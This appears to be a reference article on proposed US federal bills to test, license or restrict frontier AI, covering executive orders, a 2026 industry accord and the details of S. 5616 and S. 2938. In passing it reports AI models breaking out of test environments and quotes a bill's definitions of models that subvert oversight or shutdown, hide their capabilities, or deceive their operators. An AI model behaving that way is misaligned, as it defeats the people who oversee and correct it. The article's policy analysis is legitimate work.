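# US federal bills to require evaluation, license or limit advanced AI

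## How bills advance, and what governs AI without them

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have proposed bills to control the most advanced artificial intelligence. Some would make developers submit their strongest models for federal testing. Others would license developers or their auditors, let officials halt a dangerous model, stop the building of data centers, or ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Most of the bills target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though each bill defines them differently. As of 6 December 2026, none appears to have become law. Developers instead work under presidential orders, voluntary promises and state laws.

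### The path of a bill

Many proposals first appear as discussion drafts, which members of Congress circulate for comment. A draft has no bill number and no legal standing, and its sponsors can rewrite or drop it. In early June 2026, members of both parties released a draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily displace certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

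The first formal step is for a member of Congress to introduce the bill by filing its text. The bill receives a number beginning with "H.R." in the House of Representatives or "S." in the Senate. The chamber then refers it to the committee that handles its subject, and most bills stop there. At a meeting called a markup, committee members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold a markup, and no rule requires the chair to hold one.

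A bill that survives markup still needs floor time, which the majority's leaders control. The House can then pass it by a simple majority. The Senate also passes bills by a simple majority, but ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a contested bill needs 60 in practice. Neither party has held that many seats since early 2010. The Senate can pass a bill faster by unanimous consent, which requires no roll-call vote but fails if any senator objects. A senator tried this with an AI bill in September 2026.

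Both chambers must pass identical text before the bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Sponsors sometimes avoid much of this process by attaching their proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense authorization.

News reports often blur the difference between announcing, introducing and advancing a bill. A senator who has *announced* a bill has told the press about it but may not have filed any text. *Introducing* a bill means filing it, which requires nobody else's agreement. A bill has *advanced* only when a committee or a chamber has voted for it. Bills had made little progress by that standard in mid-September 2026, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described several bipartisan safety bills, none with a critical mass of support, and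 a president opposed to regulation.

Bills also lapse if they have not passed by the end of a Congress. Each Congress lasts two years, and the 119th ends on 3 January 2027. A member can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and goes back to committee, however far the earlier bill got. John Thune, the Republican who is now Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the previous Congress, but it lapsed. Roll Call reported that in September 2026 they were still working on a successor and had not released its text. The next Congress will bring more change than usual because Democrats take over the majority in January, as Dille (2026) noted in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. That will bring in new committee chairs, who decide which bills get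 a markup.

### What 10^26 operations means

A bill on frontier models has to define which models it covers. One common yardstick is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Training adjusts a model's internal numerical values, its parameters, over and over as the model processes data, so the total grows with the size of the model and with the amount of data. For language models a standard estimate is

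C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to about 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly what a leading AI chip of 2023 managed in practice, would need nearly 8,000 years to do that much arithmetic. A data center with 100,000 such chips would need about a month.

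The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy through President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Developers of models above the threshold had to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The threshold remains in state law and in federal bills.

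A threshold based on training compute is convenient because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. But compute is a crude measure of danger. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold can exempt a later model that is more capable than the ones its drafters had in mind. Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect, pushing unremarkable models over the threshold. A model can also gain ability by computing for longer when it answers a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

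### The powers the bills would create

The bills use quite different legal instruments, and a useful way to tell them apart is by what happens if the government does nothing.

If a bill requires only evaluation, the developer must let the government or an approved outsider test the model, but may release it whatever the testers find, and even if they never examine it. Under a licensing bill, the activity is unlawful until the government permits it, and the government can refuse permission or later withdraw it. An idle or understaffed agency therefore keeps the model off the market.

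In practice, a testing requirement can be hard to separate from a licensing requirement. If a law forbids a developer to deploy a model until testing is complete, a test that never ends has the same effect as refusing a license. The law's reach also depends on how it defines "deploy", which generally means to release, sell or give access to a model outside the developer's own custody. Some bills count internal use as well, which matters because a company can use a powerful model for its own research long before any customer sees it. Licensing can also apply to parties other than the developer. The FRONTIER Act would license private auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations.

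An emergency order lets officials suspend or restrict a particular model once they conclude that a catastrophe is imminent. Until then, development stays lawful. For example, a bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. But officials may not learn of the danger in time unless there is a separate duty to test or report.

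Limits on data centers act a step earlier, by restricting the supply of computing power. Under a moratorium, a legal halt that lasts until a stated condition is met, the government does not have to judge individual models. But a moratorium can also restrict ordinary computing, which can use the same buildings. An outright ban forbids developers to create a whole class of system, and no permit is available. Its effectiveness depends almost entirely on how the class is defined, because developers need to know before training whether the resulting system will be illegal.

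### The June 2026 order

None of these powers existed in federal statute in late 2026. The closest thing to federal oversight of frontier models came from the White House. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but the order can place a new duty on private companies only if an existing statute supplies the authority. Biden's reporting rule, for example, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The next president can also revoke an executive order by signing another.

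Trump signed the order now in force, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It is mostly about cyber defense. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up two things.

One is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which the NSA's director designates a model a "covered frontier model". The threshold has no compute figure. The other is a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". It can also help the government choose those partners, who get the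 model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

CBS News, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, described these as previews ahead of public release, which is true but imprecise. In the text, the 30 days end with the release to partners, and no fixed interval separates that from the public release. An earlier version set the window at 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Section 3 is also narrow in subject. It provides for tests of hacking ability but does not address biological weapons or models escaping their developers' control.

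The section also disclaims any authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Adam Conner still has doubts in an article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), whose full title calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The label would fit if companies felt unable to release a model without federal approval, but outsiders have had no good way to find out whether they do. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework met its 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote, and it was unclear which models it covered.

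### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a run of incidents in which AI models had broken out of test environments or into other organizations' systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

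1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
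4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and make sure that fixes happen.

The accord's name can be confusing because, on the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord is therefore about AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, not the superhuman systems that some bills would ban.

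The accord covers more subjects than the June order, since it includes biology and chemistry. It gives the government less to do, because the auditors' reports go to the company's own board. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement; the phrase "morally binding" was Trump's. The signatories did not rule out legislation. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote this passage: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps."

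One of the main disagreements behind the bills is whether such promises can substitute for a statute. House Speaker Mike Johnson had argued two weeks earlier that the companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium on development would make the country lose its lead over China. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, blames unsafe decisions on the race between developers, and wants legal liability and regulation to change that race. A company under pressure from a rival could abandon its commitments under the accord without breaking any law.

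Trump had also promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

### The testing center at the Commerce Department

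The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does the government's civilian testing of AI models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and cannot block a release or compel a company to hand over a model.

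The center's position looked weak by the end of 2026. The June order does not mention it; section 3 gives the Commerce Department a consulting role and lets the NSA decide which models are covered. In November an Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), found that the center was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version, *AP sources* (2026), reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It also uses a new name for the center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A bill that relies on Commerce to test frontier models would therefore have to strengthen the center as well as require the testing.

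### State laws and the order against them

The binding rules written specifically for frontier models were state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which has similar aims. Neither state requires developers to get a permit before releasing a model.

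On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, as Pillsbury noted. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Blocking one takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and some of the federal bills would displace state AI laws.

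## The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

Licensing was the first of these powers to get serious attention in Congress, and for a few months in 2023 the industry's best-known executive, Sam Altman of OpenAI, was asking for it. On 16 May, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces the hearing. He suggested that the government consider requiring licenses and tests to develop or release models above a certain level of capability. When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, pressed the witnesses for specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses, tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers.

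Altman wanted a licensing agency for future systems, and told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models available at the time did not require one. Senator Jon Ossoff then asked how a statute would identify the systems that did. Altman replied that a compute threshold would be easiest, but that it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

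Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She saw no need for a new agency, though she allowed that some tools might "potentially" need a license. Hirono doubted that rules about uses would be enough, since people can use the same model to write a joke or to commit election fraud, but she could not picture a workable licensing scheme either.

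### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired that subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its senior minority member. In September 2023 they published a "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act", a short outline, under five headings, of what a bill should contain. Despite its title, it was not a bill that Congress could vote on.

The first heading in the text from Senator Blumenthal's office was licensing. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. It would also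 track AI's economic effects, including on jobs, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules to keep the industry from capturing its regulator.

The other headings went well beyond frontier models:

- On liability, people whom an AI system harmed could sue the company responsible, and the oversight body could bring its own cases. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. It would also ban some harms directly, among them sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference.
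- Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that grossly violate human rights.
- Developers would disclose essential information about their models' training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and give independent researchers access to the data they need to evaluate models. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI, and providers would watermark deepfakes or label them in some other technical way. A public database would hold reports of serious incidents.
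- Companies using AI for high-risk decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer a human review. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data, and generative AI for children would face strict limits.

The framework's licensing paragraph does not say whether the license would be for a developer, like a bank's charter, or for each model, like the approval of a new drug. Its conditions are all about how a company runs itself, which suggests a license for the developer, but most people discussing it had in mind a license for each model. At the subcommittee's third hearing on AI, on 12 September, Ossoff asked whether the license would be to train a model, to sell access to it, or to use it in a product (official record in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025). Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, answered that it should mostly be a license to deploy,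 and that developers might also have to tell the regulator when a training run begins and ends. The framework also has no compute threshold, deadlines or penalties.

Blumenthal told the hearing that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Kennedy thought senators were "not nearly ready" to write a bill "that looks like somebody designed it on purpose", and expected baby steps. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, noted news reports that a bill based on the framework was coming, and said any licensing law would first have to define its key terms. Congress passed no such law, and the two senators returned to frontier models in September 2025 with a bill that would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation program and set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework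 for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported.

### The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework

In April 2024 a second group of senators (Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King) sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a much narrower framework on "extreme risks". It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and left out deepfakes, privacy and children.

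*Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), archived in AGORA, defines a frontier model as one that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure from Biden's executive order, and is either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, described these models as "still yet to be developed", so the sponsors did not expect to license anything already on the market.

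Companies selling or renting very large amounts of computing power would have to report it and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. A developer would have to notify the overseer before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from theft. It would also need a license before release, based only on an evaluation of whether the safeguards were sufficient.

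The licenses would come in tiers, which the 2023 framework did not have. A low-risk model might get a license for open release, meaning that anyone could download and run it, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or to the public in a limited form. The regulator could then restrict a model without keeping it off the market.

The senators left the choice of regulator open and listed four possibilities: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a coordinating body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign takeovers for security risks. They invited comments until 17 May. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, welcomed the framework but wanted it widened beyond its four risks, which all involve misuse. MIRI's *Response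 to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that highly autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe through loss of control even when their users mean well.

### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

The four senators turned their framework into a bill on 19 December 2024, with the Democrat Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor. MeriTalk's *Senate bill seeks to create AI safety review office in Commerce* presented the bill as built on the April framework. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) does keep the framework's subject and definitions, but it drops the license. It would let the government prohibit a model, but developers would not need permission to release one.

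The bill, S. 5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department within 180 days of becoming law. An under secretary with national security experience, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would have run it. Agencies including the Energy Department and the NSA would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill authorized $50 million, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The office would have had until one year after enactment to write its standards, evaluation and regulations.

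A developer with a covered model would have gone through these steps:

1. During development and training, it follows the office's standards for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws) and federal cybersecurity standards for protecting the model, and reports on both.
2. Before deployment, it runs an evaluation that the office has designed, and sends the office the results with a written notice.
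3. The under secretary may then open a review, and must finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice.
4. Within five days of the review's end, the office tells the developer the result. If the under secretary prohibits deployment, the developer must hear of it within the same five days.

The bill omits the April framework's requirement that developers give notice before training. The red-teaming and security standards apply as soon as a developer takes steps to start a training run, but the office might not learn of the model until its developer is ready to release it.

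The evaluation compares the model with a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without access to a frontier model. It therefore measures how much the model adds to what people can already do, which is fairer to developers than testing whether it ever produces dangerous information that is also in a library. The only ground for prohibition is an "insufficiently mitigated" risk of these kinds to national security. The under secretary cannot require the evaluation to cover anything else, so the bill does not cover MIRI's concern about loss of control. Supporters sometimes described the bill more broadly. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that backed it, called it a safeguard against the "misuse and misalignment" of frontier models in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The bill's operative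 sections deal with misalignment only where it produces one of the listed threats.

The bill required the under secretary to explain any prohibition to the developer. The developer could ask for a second review, which would take up to another 90 days, and could appeal to the secretary of commerce, who would have 90 days to decide. A developer that used every stage could wait about nine months for a final decision. The bill set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model, and a fine of up to $1 million a day for any other violation, such as skipping the evaluation.

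These penalties are severe, but the bill does not expressly forbid a developer to release a model while it is under review. The under secretary "may" review a model but does not have to, and if the office does nothing, deployment is lawful once the developer has run the evaluation and sent in the notice. A late prohibition could still work for a model that customers reach through the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch off access. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, a prohibition on day 90 would come after thousands of people had copies. The secretary could issue regulations on timing and might have closed this gap with a waiting period, but the bill did not require one.

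The definition of a covered model is also flawed. It repeats the April test and adds a third condition, that the model "is accessible to users in the United States". This covers foreign models that Americans can use online but, read literally, excludes models that their developers have not yet released, which the office was supposed to review. The sponsors cannot have intended this exclusion, and a markup would probably have fixed it.

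Like the April framework, the bill also covered hardware. Owners of data centers with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second would have to report each site's location and owner. At full theoretical speed, a data center at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers.

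The bill never got a hearing. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and the American Institute of Physics' tracker page *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no later action. The bill lapsed 15 days after its introduction, when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Romney, its lead sponsor, retired from the Senate the same day. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) marks the bill as defunct, and nobody appears to have reintroduced it.

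### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

Most of the case for licensing rested on comparisons with other dangerous technologies that the government already licenses. At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission. He wanted an agency that could revoke licenses, arguing that companies would be careful if they risked going out of business. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, preferred the Food and Drug Administration as a model. Before offering a product to a hundred million people, a developer would have to make a "safety case" that convinced outside scientists its benefits outweigh its harms. In September, Smith compared a new AI model to a new Boeing airliner, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies before an airline can fly it.

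These comparisons support different laws. A nuclear plant, Graham's comparison, needs a license before construction, which for AI would mean before training. Drug companies and aircraft makers can develop products under supervision but need approval before selling them. A deployment license does not address the risk that a model will be stolen or escape before it is deployed. S. 5616 included security standards to address theft, but its definition of "deploy" covered only access outside the developer's custody.

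Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written extensively on drug regulation, and Carson Ezell found in *An FDA for AI?* that the FDA comparison fits badly in several places if legislators apply it simplistically. A drug is a definite molecule, but it is hard to say what the regulated product is when a developer keeps updating a model and other companies build on it. Drug trials also measure how often known kinds of harm occur, whereas frontier AI poses harms whose probability nobody can reliably estimate and which may spread to people who never used the product. This is a strong objection to copying the FDA's procedures, but a weaker one to the basic idea of checking a model before release, which was most of what Marcus wanted.

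### Who would get a license, and for what

The most politically damaging objection was that licensing would protect the companies asking for it. Dick Durbin, chair of the full Judiciary Committee, said in May that he could not recall large corporations ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. The following month, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in Normal Tech's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that restricting advanced AI to licensed companies would benefit only the incumbents. Startups often cannot afford the lawyers and testers that a license requires, while large companies can. Smith conceded the danger at the September hearing, saying that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could manage it.

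The sponsors' best answer to this objection was the compute threshold. A developer that can pay for 10^26 operations is not a small business, and S. 5616 declared it the sense of Congress that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". The answer was a good one at the time, because even Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, was well under the threshold. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations at six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 framework had no compute threshold, and a phrase like "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" could cover a university's model as easily as OpenAI's.

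Open-weight developers also complained that they cannot monitor how people use a model after release, or recall it, so any rule that holds them responsible for misuse burdens them more than it burdens a company that keeps its model on its own servers. A compute threshold only postpones this problem. S. 5616 counted anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, meaning trains it further for some purpose, as a developer. Once open-weight models passed 10^26 operations, a small firm that adapted one and offered it to customers would have had to run the federal evaluation and notify the office. The April framework's tiers, which the bill dropped, would have helped because they included a license for open release.

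William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought that licensing the creation of models was futile. He told the September hearing that the parameters of even very large models fit on a USB drive, and that developers who could not train a model in the United States would train it somewhere else. He accepted licensing for AI in some high-risk uses, but dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. Blumenthal answered that "science fiction has a way of coming true". Nvidia sells the chips used to train these models, so it had a commercial interest in opposing limits on training. Dally was still right that models are easy to copy and move, which is a reason to act before release rather than after.

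No sponsor really solved the problem of defining which models to cover. Smith described a hard case to Ossoff: an academic uses few chips and little data to build an open-source model that does only four things well, one of which is helping someone design a virus. A compute threshold would miss this model, including the one in S. 5616, which required even models designed for biology to exceed 10^26 operations. A definition based on capabilities would catch it, but Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warned that terms such as "dangerous capabilities" have no self-evident or neutral meaning, and that regulators would apply them inconsistently without clear guidance. The paper described incident reporting and outside audits with government oversight as more promising, because they would let the government learn about the risks without a large new agency. The FRONTIER Act of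 2026 would later combine licensing with outside audits by licensing the auditors.

Even supporters of the 2023 framework thought it was too vague. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called for any bill to set specific criteria for the systems that need a license and let the oversight body adjust them. The 2024 bill was less flexible. At least every two years, the commerce secretary would recommend changes to its definition of covered systems, but Congress would have to pass a law to adopt them.

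Blumenthal responded to the argument that existing law was enough by saying that the country has laws on airline safety and drug safety, and nobody thinks these make car safety rules unnecessary. He and Hawley returned to the example of social media, where Congress had left the companies alone and, in their view, children had been harmed as a result. This is a fair reason to act early, but it does not show that a license is the right instrument. Smith, who called licensing "indispensable" in some high-risk scenarios, also said that it could not address every issue.

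In 2023 the sponsors could at least say that leading companies wanted a license, but within two years they had lost that argument too. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, Altman said that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that Altman and Smith both urged a hands-off approach at the hearing. By September 2026 Altman had softened his tone again, calling the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process", as quoted in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

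## The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill

On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal filed S. 2938, a bill on frontier models. It would require developers to take part in a federal testing program, which would advise Congress on permanent regulation. The bill omits the licensing requirement that came first in their 2023 framework. The full text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has five sections. A memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) contrasted the bill with proposals that would "take a hands-off approach to AI".

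The bill covers more kinds of risk than S. 5616, the Romney group's 2024 bill, but gives the government less power over each model because no official could prohibit a release.

### Which models and which developers

The bill applies to any AI system trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Unlike S. 5616, it has no further test of a model's abilities or purpose, so it would cover a weather model trained with that much computation.

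The energy secretary could propose a different definition by rule, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Like a bill, a joint resolution has to pass both chambers and go to the president. This requirement would protect companies from a department trying to widen its own reach, but Congress would have to legislate again whenever the threshold went out of date.

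A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The definition includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the duties begin before there is a model to test. But the bill does not require developers to notify the department when a run starts. The secretary would have to learn of it some other way, or treat notice as part of participating in the program.

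As under S. 5616, a firm that adapts someone else's open-weight model could count as a developer. The secretary could then ask the firm for the training data and original code, which it may never have had. The bill makes no exception for materials a developer cannot get.

### Materials, the deployment ban and the fine

The bill imposes two duties on developers, both in section 4. They must participate in the program and, on request, give the secretary the materials needed to run it. These may include the system's code, training data, weights (the trained parameters), and details of its training and architecture. The list also includes an "interface engine", probably a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model.

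Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying with both duties, and this ban expressly covers open-source releases. The ban does not cover a company that uses a model only for its own work, but the duty to participate still applies to that company. The fine applies to breaches of that duty as well as to unlawful releases. The bill therefore has some control over models that developers keep to themselves, which a deployment ban alone would not cover.

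The fine is at least $1 million for each day of the violation, an amount that was the maximum for most violations under S. 5616. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged the fine high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That is doubtful for the minimum, which comes to $365 million a year, because the largest technology companies earn many times that. The lack of an upper limit is probably the stronger deterrent. The bill does not say who would set the amount or how a developer could contest it.

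### The testing program

The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would "offer" standardized and classified tests. Its red teams would have to attack models at least as hard as the department expects real users to, including by jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training). Where feasible, the program would also arrange independent assessments by third parties. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks found and develop recommendations for containing or reducing them.

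The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition of this term takes in several quite different things:

- A loss-of-control scenario has seven variants. In one, the system "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". In another, it merely "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would cover a chatbot that answers in English after a user asks for French.
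- Scheming is behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", for example by hiding the system's true capabilities.
- The remaining incidents are a risk of weaponization by an adversary, a threat to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". An attempt at any of the listed incidents counts too.

These definitions would be far too loose for a list of offenses, but they are less harmful as a list of things to study. Some of those things are hard to study in a laboratory. Testers can check whether a model lies about its abilities, but they cannot measure its effect on the labor market, because that depends on how many employers adopt it and how they use it.

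The bill also defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics. It can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, it can "match or exceed" human performance across most domains, and it could modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". A system that only matches human performance could therefore qualify, although most writers reserve the term for systems that surpass it.

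If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would have to draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Biometric Update called this perhaps the bill's most controversial clause. Officials would have to list nationalization as one possible policy, but they could not take over a company under the bill unless Congress passed another law.

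The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and an update at least once a year. The plan would summarize the test results and recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements". It would also outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and would assess whether a new agency is needed. The Energy Department could therefore recommend the licensing that the senators left out of the bill. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the program, it would base its first plan on about nine months of testing.

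The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the duty to participate and the deployment ban have no expiry date. If the program lapsed, developers would still be required to take part in it. The same problem arises in the first 90 days, when the program might not exist yet, because the ban takes effect immediately. A court would be unlikely to fine a company for failing to do the impossible, but a committee should correct these mistakes.

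### A model does not have to pass

The bill sets no safety criteria and does not require approval, although several reports described it as an approval system. Nextgov wrote that a model could not go on the market until it met the bill's "required safety criteria". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reported that developers would have to submit information for "testing and approval before deployment". FedScoop, MeriTalk and Senator Josh Hawley's office came closer by describing a duty to submit information before deployment, though the text requires developers to submit only what the secretary requests.

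Under section 4, a developer that has joined the program and answered every request could release a model immediately after the department's red team formally reported that it would be a real help to someone building a weapon. The bill does not require the developer to follow the program's recommendations, and it does not let the secretary block the release. It also sets no deadline for the tests and does not require them to finish before the release. In the terms used earlier, S. 2938 is an evaluation mandate, but a fairly weak one, since the department need not test a given model at all.

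The best argument on the other side is that the bill doesn't define "participate". The department could decide that a developer participates only if it waits for the final report, or could keep requesting materials and treat the developer as noncompliant until they arrive. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, may have had this leverage in mind when he called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as quoted in Reason.

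A developer that had handed over everything would have a good case in court. The bill gives the secretary no general power to write rules, and since 2024 federal courts have interpreted unclear statutes without deferring to the agency. But a company that lost might owe $1 million or more for every day since the release, so many would rather wait for the report. A sentence in the bill defining participation would settle the question.

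Patrick Coyle, who writes about chemical security rules, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, argued that compulsory disclosure backed by a heavy penalty makes the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" and that it is certain to turn into active regulation. He added that the bill does not prohibit the Energy Department from regulating. That point is weak, because an agency can regulate only if Congress gives it the power to do so. His prediction is easier to defend. The bill requires the department to collect evidence and use it to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and an agency that has spent a year preparing to regulate an industry seldom recommends against regulation.

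### Weights, money and the Energy Department

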